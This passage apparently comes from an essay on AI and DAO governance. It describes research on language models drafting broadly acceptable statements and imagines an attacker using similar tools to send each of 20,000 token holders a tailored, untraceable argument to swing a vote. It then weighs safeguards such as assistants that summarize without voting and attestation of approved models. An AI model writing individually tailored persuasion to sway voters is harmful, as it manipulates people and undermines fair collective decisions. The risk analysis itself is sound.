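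The survey also describes research at Google DeepMind that used language models to write statements that people with different views could accept. A DAO could use such a tool to settle disagreements before a vote. An attacker could use similar technology to write a different argument for each of 20,000 token holders, telling one that version 4 saves money and another that it protects children. Unlike bribes, these messages would leave no payments to trace. How many votes they would change is uncertain, but an attacker who needs only a narrow majority might not have to change many.

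Members could limit the danger by letting assistants summarize proposals and check code but not vote. That would keep people responsible for the outcome, though it would probably raise turnout less. If members let assistants vote, they could demand proof that each assistant ran an approved model. Somebody would then have to approve that model and all its updates.
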